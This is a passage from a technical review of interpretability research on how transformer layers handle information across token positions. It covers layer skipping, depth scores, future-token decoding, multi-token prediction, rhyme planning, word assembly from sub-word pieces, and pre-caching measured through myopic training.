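Cheng and colleagues measured the intrinsic dimension of the states at the last token of 20-token passages from three collections of text. Their five models all had 32 layers and streams of 4,096 numbers, but the intrinsic dimension was only on the order of ten. It rose to a peak across the layers and then fell. In four of the models, the peak began at layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. Simple classifiers trained on the states in this range did well at detecting scrambled word order and implausible sentences, while information about surface details such as sentence length had started to fade. The peak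 was absent in untrained models and much smaller when the researchers shuffled the words.

They too call the change a phase transition, but it may not be the same one. The peak ends around layer 20 of 32, close to where the cosine changes sign in many Qwen 2.5 models, but it begins far lower. In the fifth model, OPT-6.7B, the peak ran only from layer 17 to layer 23. If the two changes have a common cause, later positions in OPT should keep using new information from higher layers than they do in Llama. A skipping experiment could test this.

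Across the 15 combinations of model and text collection, an earlier start to the peak went with better next-token prediction (a rank correlation of 0.65 between the start of the peak and the prediction error). But there are only five models, so OPT's late peak could account for much of this correlation, and the models also differ in their training data.

Gupta and colleagues use "phase transition" for another change, the point after which a model answering a multiple-choice question no longer collects the answer options from the prompt. Together, the results suggest several changes that often fall in the middle third of a model's layers, but there is only weak evidence that a single switch controls them all.

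### Do deeper models stretch out the same computation?

The Llama results raise the question of what a deeper model does with its extra layers. It could repeat the work of a shallower model and then go further, or spread the same work over more steps. Csordás and colleagues compared Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers, with Qwen 2.5 14B, which has 48. They ran the same text through both and fitted a linear map from every layer of the small model to every layer of the large one, 1,344 maps in all. For layer *l* of the small model and layer *m* of the large one, they measured the relative error of the prediction:

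$$E(l,m)=\frac{\lVert h_m^{14B}-f_{l,m}(h_l^{1.5B})\rVert_2}{\lVert h_m^{14B}\rVert_2}$$

The best match for a layer was usually the layer at the same relative depth in the other model. Layer 24 of the large model, for example, would correspond to about layer 14 of the small one. If the large model had completed the small model's computation by layer 28 and then done something new, the maps would have failed for its last 20 layers. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the 14B model is more likely a stretched version of the 1.5B model than one with entirely new kinds of computation.

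Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, found a similar correspondence without fitting any maps. They checked which texts have similar states at each layer of 24 open-weight models. The texts that were similar to each other changed from layer to layer within a model but were roughly the same at corresponding layers of different models. This supports the general pattern, for which the only other evidence comes from one pair of Qwen models.

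A deeper model could compute something new even if its stages come in the same order as a smaller model's. Every language model starts from the tokens it has read and ends with a prediction, so some correspondence between early layers and between late layers is unavoidable. A linear map could also predict most of the deeper model's state and miss a small part that matters. For example, if the state is (10, 10, 1) and the map predicts (10, 10, 0), the relative error is only 0.07, but the last number could be a result that the small model cannot compute.

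*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) splits a model's prediction error into parts and finds that the part due to limited depth falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers. Going from 20 to 40 layers would halve that part, and halving it again would take 80 layers. One explanation it examines is that many similar layers each make a noisy contribution, and adding layers mainly averages out the noise. This would fit the stretched-computation account, in which deeper models improve steadily without reaching a new kind of result at a particular depth.

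### Can training move the shift?

Models that write out long chains of reasoning are much better at hard problems, but Hu and colleagues found no consistent difference between them and base models in how many layers they use for each token. On GSM8K, the cosine depth of the reasoning-distilled models equals that of the base models at 1.5B and 14B, and is lower at 32B. It is higher only at 7B, where the base model has the unstable value of 0.43. The distilled models seem to gain from producing more tokens rather than from processing each one more deeply. However, they learned by imitating another model's solutions, so the result doesn't cover models that learned to reason through reinforcement learning, where a model practises on problems and training rewards correct answers.

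Csordás and colleagues tried to teach Llama 3.2 3B to use more depth by fine-tuning it on arithmetic for 10,000 steps. When they erased the states of individual tokens, they found that the effect of fine-tuning was mostly confined to the last one or two tokens before the answer. The rest of the problem still stopped mattering at about the same depth as before. Their heat maps made the fine-tuning look more successful, because skipping upper layers now had larger effects on later positions, but the maps keep only the largest effect at any position. In small models that they trained on arithmetic from scratch, later steps of a calculation did use higher layers, though they judged this from a handful of examples.

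Fine-tuning had a larger effect in the study by Curth and colleagues. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories such as "Michael has a son called John. John has a sister named Elizabeth", from which the model must infer that Elizabeth is Michael's daughter. They updated all the weights in some models and used LoRA to make small adjustments to only the attention components in others.

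The researchers then traced the relations with the same swapping method they had used on the pretrained models. In both groups, information about earlier relations now passed into the columns of later family words, as if the model were combining relations before it reached the question. In the models whose weights were all trainable, this happened at all depths. This is good evidence that the upper layers of a transformer can compute information for later positions if training requires it.

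But those models lost their general ability to model language and did worse on stories longer than any they had trained on. The LoRA models kept both abilities, but their lowest layers still did not mix the meanings of different tokens. Curth and colleagues suggest that a general-purpose model has to reserve some layers for basic processing, which limits how many it can devote to one task. Curth and colleagues also used a learning rate ten times that of Csordás and colleagues, which may help explain why fine-tuning had so little effect on Llama.

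Changes to the training procedure can move the shift without such damage. For example, the models that Kapl and colleagues grew during training had higher depth scores than their ordinary model. On a task that requires tracking variables, the tuned lens could read the ordinary model's answers almost as accurately at layer 18 of 24 as at the top. In the grown models, the lens's accuracy kept rising to the last layer. The best grown model solved 18.6% of a set of maths word problems, against 13.8% for the ordinary one, although both predicted ordinary text equally well.

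Kapl and colleagues also tested LayerNorm scaling, a change to the normalisation step that other researchers had designed to make upper layers more useful. Measured by the depth score, it instead moved the effects to lower layers.

Architecture may also matter. *DepthBench* (2026) compares ways of connecting layers, including hyper-connections, which replace the single residual stream with several parallel ones. With hyper-connections and a few related designs, the deep layers kept doing distinct work, whereas in other architectures they became increasingly alike. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) reports that layers are less effective on average in deeper models that are otherwise comparable. Both papers use a score based on how much skipping a layer changes the layers above it. Effects within the same token position can raise this score, so a higher score does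 not by itself show that upper layers write more for later positions.

### Do harder problems use more layers?

If a model solves a problem in steps, harder problems should need more layers. To test this, Csordás and colleagues used the depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's effect on later positions. For the weights, they averaged the effect of skipping layer *s* over all the layers above it:

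$$e_s=\frac{1}{L-s}\sum_{l=s+1}^{L}\max_{t>t_s}D_t(s,l)$$

$D_t(s,l)$ is the same relative change as in the heat maps, and the split position $t_s$ lies within the answer. Dividing by $L-s$ keeps a high layer from getting a low value merely because it has few layers above it. Another version uses changes in the output probabilities.

They used 20 problems from each difficulty level of MATH, a collection of competition problems, and 20 questions for each number of steps in MQuAKE, where a model must combine facts (for instance, to name the capital of the country where an author was born). In the Llama and Qwen 3 models they tested, the score did not rise with difficulty or the number of steps.

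The depth score could change little even if the shift moved by several layers. Suppose that in an 80-layer model, skipping any of the lower 40 layers has an effect of 1 and skipping any of the upper 40 has an effect of 0.05. The depth score is 22.4. If skipping any of layers 41 to 45 also had an effect of 1 on harder problems, the score would be 24.5. Moving the shift up five layers would thus raise the score by only about two, which could be hard to detect with 20 problems per level.

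Taking the maximum over positions may also hide differences between easy and hard problems. Even an easy solution probably contains at least one token that depends heavily on earlier ones, and that token can set the maximum. The written solutions in MATH also spell out their intermediate steps, so a harder problem has more steps, but each token may be no harder to predict. MQuAKE is the better test because its answers are short.

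Hu and colleagues compared effective depth on HellaSwag, GSM8K and AIME24, a set of difficult high-school competition math problems, and concluded that it stays largely the same. For the instruct models, the relative depths by cosine sign are as follows.

| Qwen 2.5 Instruct | HellaSwag | GSM8K | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 7B | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| 14B | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
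| 32B | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

In all four models, the sign changes three to five layers later on GSM8K than on HellaSwag. The task seems to have a small effect on where the sign changes, but difficulty cannot explain it, because the sign changes earlier on AIME24 than on the much easier GSM8K. The two lens measures vary less and don't follow this order.

Wang and colleagues found that whether the shift moves with the task can depend on how it is measured. By KL divergence, five of seven models settled later on questions about tables than on GSM8K. Qwen 2.5 3B, for example, settled at layer 32 of 36 on tables and at layer 27 on GSM8K. Llama 3.1 8B settled three layers earlier on tables. By top-5 overlap, models settled at about the same depth on both tasks.

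Gupta and colleagues, by contrast, argue that models use their depth flexibly. They recorded the earliest layer at which the tuned lens's top token matched the model's final prediction. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B, which both have 32 layers, this happened at around layer 5 for determiners such as "the", and closer to layer 20 for nouns, verbs and adjectives. For three-token answers, the average in Pythia was about layer 27 for the first token, 20 for the second and 12 for the third.

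The result for determiners is weak evidence that the model works them out early, because the lens tends to output very common words in the lowest layers. When the final choice is "the", the lens will be right from early on even if the model has done nothing to work it out. Gupta and colleagues make much the same connection. The result for three-token answers is harder to explain this way, because "York" is not a default guess, though it is very easy to predict after "New". These findings show that some predictions become readable earlier than others, but not where a layer stops working for later positions.

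The family stories of Curth and colleagues allow a more careful comparison, because difficulty depends only on the number of relations to combine, from two to ten, and the answer is always a single token. In the smaller pretrained models, correct answers could be read with the logit lens from about the same layer for short and long stories. In several larger models, including Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, logit-lens accuracy began to rise several layers earlier for the short stories.

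They think that Hu and colleagues missed such differences because they averaged over many tokens and defined difficulty more loosely. Suppose only five of an answer's 100 tokens require real reasoning. If those five need four more layers on a hard problem, the average depth rises by just 0.2 layers.

A second reason for the conflict is that the studies measure different things, so both results can be correct. Suppose a longer story requires four more layers of work in the column that produces the answer. The answer will then appear four layers later in the lens readout. The depth score will not change, because that work happens after the other columns have supplied their information, and no later position uses its result.

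The swapping experiments give more direct evidence about the shift because they trace how information moves between positions. In longer stories, that movement started in lower layers, but there was little evidence in the pretrained models that it continued into higher ones. Information also tended to reach the final column earlier, though this pattern disappeared in a version with more varied relations. Each comparison used at most 30 stories.

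## Do early layers predict future tokens or supply material for them?

Later positions use what the lower layers write at earlier positions, but the skipping and swapping experiments don't show whether this output predicts future tokens or only helps later positions make their own predictions. Researchers have found states that predict future tokens, mostly a few tokens ahead or in special tasks such as rhyming. In the best-understood computations in the lowest layers, however, earlier positions supply pieces that later positions combine.

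### Decoding later tokens from one state

In 2023, Pal and colleagues tested how well the tokens after the next one can be decoded from a single state. They used GPT-J-6B, which has 28 layers, and 1,000 positions where the model had predicted the next token correctly. Two of their decoders were linear maps, one from the state to the vocabulary and one from the state to the final state of a later column. The other two copied the state into the last position of an unrelated prompt, at the same layer, and ran the model from there. One of these used an ordinary text prompt, such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about", and the other used ten vectors, trained separately for each layer to make the model predict the later token.

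The table gives the accuracy of each method at its best layer, for a state at position *t*.

| Method | Token *t* + 1 | Token *t* + 2 | Token *t* + 3 | Token *t* + 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| linear map to the vocabulary | 85.7% | 27.5% | 19.4% | 14.7% |
| linear map to a later final state | 98.0% | 29.2% | 19.0% | 15.8% |
| state moved into an ordinary prompt | 97.0% | 20.8% | 30.0% | 36.5% |
| state moved into a trained prompt | 97.0% | 48.4% | 43.7% | 46.9% |

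With the linear maps, accuracy falls with distance. It rises with the ordinary prompt because both prompt methods also give the model the real tokens in between. To predict "City", for example, the model receives the state from "in" and the words "New York". Each step adds more real text, so the prediction gets easier whatever the state contains. The linear maps are therefore the cleaner measure of what one state reveals, and they predict only 16% of tokens correctly at *t* + 4.

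Any such decoder needs a control, because neighbouring words are correlated. If a state encodes "New", a decoder can learn to predict "York" from that alone. Pal and colleagues compared their results at *t* + 2 with a bigram model, which predicts from counts of word pairs in 900,000 documents. The bigram model was right 20.1% of the time, the ordinary prompt about as often, and the trained prompt more than twice as often. A stricter control would put a state from some other text into the trained prompt, keep the real tokens, and count only the accuracy lost.

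With the trained prompt, accuracy at *t* + 2 was highest at layer 14, while accuracy for the next token was highest at the last layer. The architecture forces part of the decline in *t* + 2 accuracy after layer 14, because a state inserted at a higher layer has fewer layers above it that can carry its information to later positions. A state inserted after layer 28 can't affect the prediction of token *t* + 2 at all, whatever it contains. The peak at layer 14 therefore may not mean that information about future tokens is greatest in the middle of the network.

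The linear maps don't have this limitation, and they don't peak at layer 14. Averaged over short and long tokens, the reported results for the map to a later final state are about 25% at that layer and 29.2% at the map's best layer. So the layer where future tokens are easiest to decode depends on the decoder.

Much of what the trained prompt recovered was easy to predict. Its accuracy at *t* + 2 was 26% when the model's confidence was below 30%, and 95% when confidence was above 90%. Long names weren't the main reason for the prompt's accuracy, since its accuracy on names of several tokens was 44%, slightly below average.

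### How far ahead does the information reach?

In ordinary text, information about future tokens doesn't seem to reach far ahead. *Where's the Plan?* trained linear decoders at every layer of three large models on passages from the Pile, a general collection of text. Accuracy fell steadily with distance. At eight tokens ahead, no layer's decoder did better than a baseline that uses only token frequencies. That baseline is weak because it ignores correlations between neighbouring words. The decoders were trained on only 1,000 passages, so they may have missed fainter information.

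Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, avoided decoders of this kind because a decoder may learn part of the task itself. They trained a separate network to compress a large set of states into one of a limited number of codes, then counted how often each code for the prompt occurred together with each code for a later state. From these counts they calculated the mutual information:

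$$I(A;B)=\sum_{a,b}p(a,b)\,\log_2\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

Suppose there are two equally common codes on each side. If the prompt's code always determines the later one, the mutual information is 1 bit. If the two match three times out of four, it is 0.19 bits, and if they are unrelated it is zero.

The prompt's code summarised every position and every layer except the last. The later code summarised the final state of a column that the model added while generating. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained small models on two artificial tasks. In one, the models continued sentences from an invented grammar, where mostly local rules decide which token may follow, and the mutual information fell to about a fifth of its starting value within ten tokens.

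The other task was to find a path through a small graph. The prompt listed the graph's edges in random order, and the model had to write out the nodes from a fixed start to a fixed goal. Here the information that the prompt's code shared with each node stayed high along the path. When only two nodes lay between start and goal, the code shared more information with the second than with the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the model may work backwards from the goal.

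Part of the difference between the tasks could have a simpler explanation. The list of edges largely determines the answer, so a model that merely stored the list accurately would also have codes that share information with the later path. Codes made directly from the input tokens would be a useful comparison. The same experiments include a partial control, because each graph had two correct paths and one decoy. On short paths, the prompt's code shared 7.6 times as much information with the correct path the model didn't choose as with the decoy. On long paths, the ratio was only 1.45.

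These measurements pool nearly all the layers, so they can't show that the early ones do the planning. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues measured the layers separately in an 8-layer model trained on web text. The highest layers, not the middle ones, shared the most information with the final states of both the current column and the next. This doesn't show that the next column uses information from those layers, because the top of one column largely determines which token enters the next, and that alone would make their states related.

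### Training on several future tokens

In ordinary training, each column gets an error signal of its own only for the next token. Multi-token prediction adds further output heads, so that the column of "in" must predict both "New" and "York". With *k* heads, the error at position *t* is

$$\ell_t=-\frac{\log p_1(\text{token } t+1)+\dots+\log p_k(\text{token } t+k)}{k}$$

where $p_m$ is the distribution from head *m* at that position. Training reduces the average of these errors over the text. With *k* = 1, this is ordinary training. Models trained with several heads can still generate one token at a time, using only the first head.

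If ordinary training already made models encode many future tokens, the extra heads used in multi-token training should change little. In *LightMTP*, Czinczoll, de Melo and colleagues (2026) compared several versions of multi-token training in 24-layer models with about 1.4 billion parameters. One of their own versions predicts the model's internal states at later positions instead of tokens. They trained linear decoders on the last layer's output to predict up to 20 tokens ahead. Multi-token training generally made nearby future tokens easier to decode, but often made next-token prediction somewhat worse. The version that helped most at two to five tokens ahead did worse than ordinary training from twelve tokens onwards.

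Later positions cannot read the last layer's output, so they cannot use future-token information in the form these decoders found there. Training may also have changed lower layers, however. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine four numbers to reach a target, the model solved 46.4% of problems with new targets after ordinary training and 58.9% after the best version of multi-token training. The better models' first steps also more often left the target reachable. Czinczoll and colleagues also tried an extra training term that made future tokens even easier to decode, but it made the models slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

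The largest differences come from tasks where the first token depends on the last. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a star graph in which two paths lead out from a start node, and the model must write the path that ends at a given goal. With ordinary training, accuracy stayed at chance, 50%. Training the model to predict just two tokens at a time raised it to 100%.

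Ordinary training fails here because the model is given the correct earlier nodes while it learns. After the first step, each node has only one outgoing edge, so the model can follow the edges and ignore the goal. Ordinary training improved when this shortcut was removed by making the path branch at every step, but multi-token training still did better in most settings. On a logic puzzle called 3-SAT, predicting seven tokens instead of one raised accuracy from 10.4% to 87.5%. On Countdown, accuracy rose only from 60.3% to 64.9%.

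Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, by contrast, found no consistent difference between the two kinds of training. The multi-token model solved more of the long paths (85% against 60%) but slightly fewer of the short ones (88% against 92%), and the information the prompt shared with later steps was similar in both models. Their tasks didn't include a graph designed to make ordinary training fail.

Huang and colleagues also worked out what a simplified two-layer model does on the smallest star graph, where the answer is the path from start to middle to goal. At the start node's position, attention in the first layer reads the goal from the prompt. The second layer finds the node with an edge to the goal, and that node is the next token. A decoder could therefore recover token *t* + 2 from the state at *t* after the first layer. But the model uses that token to choose token *t* + 1, so this is current-token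 computation.

### Rhymes chosen before the line begins

Rhyming provides the best-known causal evidence that a model can represent a word well before writing it. In 2025, Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", where the second line should make sense and end with a word such as "rabbit". The researchers split the model's activity into features, patterns that each correspond to something recognisable, which they could suppress or add. Features for possible rhymes were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

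They then suppressed the features for the natural rhyme and added those for another word. Across 25 poems, the model ended the line with the added word 70% of the time. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) recounts that the change worked only at the line break, and that the researchers found features for a planned word in about half of the poems they examined. Suppressing "rabbit" also changed the words leading up to the rhyme.

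That last result matters under the strict definition in *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?*, which counts a representation as a plan only if it helps cause both the planned word and the earlier words that make it fit. One example is a feature for "accountant" that makes the model write "an" instead of "a". By this definition, the study found that models often identify a rhyme in advance but seldom plan far ahead.

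The layers involved are clearer in Gemma-3-27B, the one model in *Where's the Plan?* that relied on the line break. The experiment swapped states between pairs of couplets that differed in the last word of the first line, such as "fright" and "fear". Up to about layer 30 of 62, swapping the state of the rhyme word changed the rhyme. In later layers, swapping the state of the line break changed it instead, in 63% of completions at the best layer, 33. Five attention heads, in layers 28 and 30, carried most of the information from the word to the line break.

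So the lower half of Gemma-3-27B stores information at the line break that later positions use in higher layers, much as the layer-skipping results suggest. But that information may not be a predicted word. The experiment counted any word with the new rhyme as a success, so the line break might encode only the sound "-ear", with "appear" selected at a later position. The evidence for a predicted word is stronger in Claude, where the added features produced a particular word. The Gemma result also comes from only five pairs of prompts.

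In Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.1 70B, swapping the line break's state had almost no effect, even though the rhyme was decodable there. Swapping the rhyme word's own state was effective in both the lower and upper layers. These models seem to attend back to the rhyme word while generating the second line, as Qwen3-8B does with a name it has to copy.

Smaller models show even less evidence of planning. Jacopin added features for a new rhyme at each position of a prompt in Gemma 2 2B, and the probability of "around" rose from about 0.00000005 to 0.457 at a single position. The result resembled Claude's, but that position was the last one before the rhyme, so the change affected only the next token. A correction in July 2026 added that changing the line break had no effect in either Gemma 2 2B or Llama 3.2 1B, the other model tested.

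### Words assembled from pieces

The way early layers supply material for future tokens is easiest to see when a word spans several tokens. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) split English words that a model normally processes as one token, for example "poor" into "po" and "or", to check whether the state at the last piece comes to resemble the state the model computes for the intact word.

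To separate the roles of attention and the feed-forward part, Busigin and Pinter compared pairs of words in Llama 2 7B that share their second piece, such as "po" + "or" and "err" + "or". The model reconstructs "poor" well and "error" badly. When they took the second layer's attention output at "or" in "poor" and inserted it at "or" in "error", the result moved towards "poor". Over thousands of such pairs, this closed 53% of the gap between bad and good reconstruction. The attention output alone pointed only very weakly towards the whole word.

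The other pairs share the first piece, as in "fo" + "lder" and "fo" + "od". For these pairs, swapping the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, while swapping the same layer's feed-forward output closed 53%. Attention therefore brings in a signal about the first piece, and the feed-forward part combines that signal with the second piece.

The state at "fo" is the same whether "lder" or "od" follows, because later tokens cannot affect it. It cannot predict both words correctly, yet the next position can use it to assemble either one. A state's usefulness to later positions is therefore poor evidence that it contains a correct prediction. Such a state might still contain a guess about what comes next, but assembling the word doesn't depend on that guess being right.

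In longer words, the middle pieces relay information from the first piece to the end of the word. Busigin and Pinter replaced the states of the middle pieces with states from another word that had the same middle pieces but a different first one. Because the middle pieces were the same, any damage at the end of the word had to come from changing the information they had picked up from the first piece. In five-token words, each middle position mattered for only two or three layers, and this range moved up by about one layer with each position. Replacing all the middle states at once did 1.6 times as much damage as the separate replacements added together, so the relays partly duplicate one another.

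The same division of work appeared in all twelve models tested, within the first 6 to 30% of layers. Models that encode the relative distance between tokens, such as Llama, needed one to five layers for it, while models that learn a separate vector for each absolute position needed five to ten. The method covers only words that also exist as single tokens, so rare names, which need assembly most, remain untested.

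Early layers also seem to concentrate on nearby text. A team at Google DeepMind compared a token's state in a long text with its state when the model saw only the last few tokens. With five tokens of context, the two states were much more alike in early layers than in later ones, and the similarity fell gradually over roughly the first ten layers. The states were never identical, so some information from further back arrives early. Full stops, commas and line breaks depended on distant text in earlier layers than word fragments did. The team suggests that the state at a comma may summarise the preceding clause. Later positions could use that summary even though it wouldn't predict any particular word.

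## Do models learn to prepare for future tokens at the expense of the current one?

Attention at the end of "folder" can pick up a signal about "fo". The model may have computed that signal anyway, to predict what follows "fo" (breadcrumbs), or only because the next position would need it (pre-caching). Layer skipping can't distinguish the two cases, so Wu and colleagues compared models trained under different rules.

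### How errors at later positions train earlier ones

Suppose a model in training reads "Madison Square Garden is located in" and gives "New" too low a probability. Training traces this error back from the top of the column of "in" to everything that affected it. If a head in layer 30 used the value at "Garden", the trace continues through that value into the column of "Garden" and down through what layers 1 to 29 computed there. The resulting adjustment makes that column more useful for predicting "New", even if it doesn't help predict "is", the token right after "Garden".

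For a text with three predictions, the gradients form a grid. As before, $g_{ij}$ is the gradient of the error at position *j* with respect to the weights as used at position *i*:

$$\begin{pmatrix} g_{11} & g_{12} & g_{13}\\ 0 & g_{22} & g_{23}\\ 0 & 0 & g_{33}\end{pmatrix}$$

The entries below the diagonal are zero because a later position can't affect an earlier prediction. Ordinary training follows the sum of all the entries. Only the off-diagonal terms, $g_{12}$, $g_{13}$ and $g_{23}$, reward pre-caching, and myopic training removes them. It treats the states of earlier positions as fixed numbers, so errors at "in" can no longer change what the model computes at "Garden". The model still attends to those states, and it learns how to use them because Wu and colleagues let later errors train the key and value matrices applied to them.

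A model is myopic, by their definition, if its weights $\tilde\theta$ satisfy

$$\tilde\theta\in\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_i \ell_i(\tilde\theta,\dots,\tilde\theta,\theta)$$

The last entry in the brackets stands for the weights used at position *i*, and the other entries stand for the weights used at earlier positions. So no other weights would give better current predictions from the same earlier states. The myopia gap is the loss of the myopic model minus the loss of the ordinary one, and it is small if breadcrumbs are enough.

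The gap doesn't directly measure how much preparing for future tokens worsens the current prediction. Suppose a model computes a single number, *s*, at position 1 and uses it again at position 2. The error is $(s-1)^2$ at position 1 and $(s-3)^2$ at position 2. Ordinary training gives *s* = 2, with a total error of 2, while myopic training gives *s* = 1, with a total error of 4. The gap is 2 because myopic training lowers the error at position 1 by 1 and raises the error at position 2 by 3. Wu and colleagues call these changes the myopia bonus and the myopia malus, and point out that both can be large even when the gap is small.

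The reverse can happen too. If position 1 has room for two numbers, one for itself and one for position 2, ordinary training can set both correctly at no cost to either prediction. Myopic training leaves the second number at whatever value it started with, so the measured gap may be large although preparation was free. (The formal definition compares the ordinary model with the best possible myopic one, which would have the right second number by luck.)

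To measure more directly how much preparing for future tokens worsens the current prediction, Wu and colleagues train a second model that reads the states at earlier tokens from a frozen ordinary model. Those states already contain any preparation, so the second model can use all its computation for the current prediction. The amount by which it outperforms the ordinary model is called the local myopia bonus.

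### A task that requires preparation

Wu and colleagues first tested a task that a small model can hardly solve without pre-caching. Each position receives a random number $x_n$ and a switch $z_n$, which is 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise. The model must output

$$y_n=z_n\sum_{i=1}^{10}\sin(10x_{n-i})+(1-z_n)\,x_n$$

When the switch is off, the answer at position *n* is the current number, $x_n$. When it is on, the answer is the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the ten preceding numbers. The sum leaves out $x_n$, so computing $\sin(10x_n)$ at position *n* never helps with the answer there.

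The models had two layers. In the simplest solution, layer 1 computes the sine at every position and attention in layer 2 adds up the ten results. Otherwise, layer 2 has to collect ten raw numbers and compute all their sines at once. This is much harder, because attention takes weighted averages. The inputs 0.1 and 0.3 have the same average as 0.2 and 0.2, but their sines add up to 0.98 rather than 1.82, so a head that averages the raw inputs cannot distinguish the two pairs.

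| Error after | *p* = 0.01 | *p* = 0.1 | *p* = 0.3 | *p* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary training | 0.096 | 0.016 | 0.0030 | 0.0074 |
| myopic training | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.26 |

The errors are divided by *p* to make the columns comparable. A model that always answers zero has an error of 1.26, and the myopic model did barely better. With *p* = 0.01, there is about a 90% chance that none of the next ten positions will need a given sine, but the ordinary model still learned to compute it.

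Linear decoders could recover $\sin(10x_n)$ from the state after layer 1, but not from the state before it. The decoders could not have computed the sine themselves, since $x_n$ and $\sin(10x_n)$ have almost no linear correlation. This is clear evidence that next-token training can produce pre-caching. Later positions can't read the output of layer 2, so the pre-caching could only happen in layer 1, and the result doesn't show where a deeper model would do it.

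### A small gap in ordinary text

For natural language, Wu and colleagues trained 12-layer, 124-million-parameter GPT-2 models from scratch on 4.6 million passages from MS MARCO, a reading-comprehension dataset. They cut each passage to 64 tokens.

| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| ordinary | 3.28 |
| myopic | 3.40 |
| locally myopic, with earlier states from the ordinary model | 3.26 |
| no access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

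Reading earlier positions lowers the loss by 2.05 in the ordinary model and by 1.93 in the myopic one, so about 94% of the benefit of context remains when no position learns to prepare for later ones. Most of what this model uses from earlier positions seems to be breadcrumbs, which are features computed to predict the current token that also help predict later ones.

The local myopia bonus is only 0.02, which suggests that the ordinary model sacrifices little performance on the current token. This figure is a lower limit, because a better-trained second model might have gained more. On a sample of text from books, the myopic model did slightly better than the ordinary one at the start of a sequence and worse later. We would expect this if preparation uses a little capacity and helps only once there are earlier states to read.

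Pre-caching seems to matter more in larger models. In the Pythia family, the gap increased with size from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. But these runs started from fully trained models, because the experiment's 10 million passages were too few to train the larger ones from scratch. The gap therefore reflects how far myopic training undid existing preparation, not what a model would have learned without that preparation. The largest model was also trained for about 156,000 updates and the smallest for about 20,000, so the largest had more opportunity to change. Hanna and Ameisen similarly found that planning ability increased with size in Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

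Pre-caching also seems to use positions where the current token is easy to predict. Wu and colleagues trained models to multiply numbers of up to five digits, padded with zeros to either five or ten digits. The extra zeros are easy to predict, so useful computation at those positions can only help with later answers. With more padding, the ordinary model became more accurate, while the myopic model's accuracy on two five-digit numbers fell from 39% to 5%. Wu and colleagues think the myopic model did worse partly because longer inputs make the relevant digits harder to find, so the ordinary model's improvement is the better evidence of pre-caching.

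They also measured the two parts of the gradient throughout Pythia-410M's original training. The part for the current prediction was always larger, even though the part for future predictions has far more terms in a long text. This does not show that preparation is unimportant, because a smaller gradient can still have a lasting effect if it keeps pointing in the same direction.

### Does preparation compete with prediction?

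If preparing for later tokens harms the current prediction, separating the two computations should improve that prediction. Monea and colleagues tested this by adding a second column after every token. The first column reads the token and stores information for later positions, and the second makes the prediction. Later positions can read a prediction column only if it is among the most recent 64. Adding the second column lowered the loss by 0.042 to 0.068 in models with 53 million to 1.678 billion parameters.

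The second column also gives the model more computation before each prediction, which could lower the loss by itself. As a control, Monea and colleagues trained models with the same extra columns but made the second one do both jobs. The separated models' loss was still lower by about 0.02 at every size, which is close to the local myopia bonus in GPT-2. The two numbers measure different things, but both suggest that preparing for future tokens makes predictions of the current one slightly worse.

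Langford, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *Almost Free State Prediction Separation*, tried a stricter separation in a model with a billion parameters. Their prediction stream reads the ordinary columns but writes no keys or values, so its computation can affect later positions only through the chosen token. With the same number of training tokens, the loss fell from 2.8957 to 2.8673, but running the second stream almost doubles the arithmetic in training. When the ordinary model was trained on enough extra tokens to match that arithmetic, its loss was 0.006 lower than that of the version that used the stream throughout. Versions that added the stream partway through training kept an advantage of 0.005 to 0.009 over the ordinary model. The improvement at equal token counts therefore overstates how much combining the two jobs worsens prediction.

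### Features that serve neither the current prediction nor a later one

A feature can also appear at a position where it has no use because it is useful at other positions. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so a computation that improves predictions at some positions also runs at the others. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, call this circuit sharing.

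To separate it from the other causes, they pick one state, at position *i* after layer *k*, and compute the gradient twice. The second time, they treat that state as a constant, which blocks every route through it. Writing $\ell_j^{\mathrm{sg}}$ for the error at position *j* with these routes blocked, the gradient has three parts:

$$\text{direct}=\nabla\ell_i-\nabla\ell_i^{\mathrm{sg}}$$

$$\text{pre-cached}=\sum_{j>i}\big(\nabla\ell_j-\nabla\ell_j^{\mathrm{sg}}\big)$$

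$$\text{shared}=\sum_j\nabla\ell_j^{\mathrm{sg}}$$

The ordinary gradient is exactly the sum of three parts. The direct part comes from the current prediction through the chosen state, and the pre-cached part comes from later predictions through the same state. The shared part comes from all paths that don't pass through that state.

Circuit sharing makes breadcrumbs harder to distinguish from pre-caching. Myopic training does not prevent circuit sharing, so a myopic model can develop a feature that is useless for the current prediction but helps later ones. Some of the 94% that GPT-2 kept may be of this kind.

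Rofin and colleagues illustrated the difference with two artificial tasks. In the first, a two-layer model reads ten random tokens and then repeats the most frequent one. A single attention layer can count the tokens, and myopic models with the usual shared weights solved the task perfectly. In the second, the model has to find the token that most often followed "A". Layer 1 needs to record at each position whether the preceding token was "A", so that layer 2 can find the positions to count. This record doesn't help predict the next random token, so training encourages it only through pre-caching. On the first answer token, ordinary models were 99% accurate and myopic ones 76%.

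Induction heads have the same structure. Pre-caching therefore matters most for computations that build up over several attention layers. A myopic model can learn such a computation only if each intermediate result also improves predictions at some of the positions where the model computes it.

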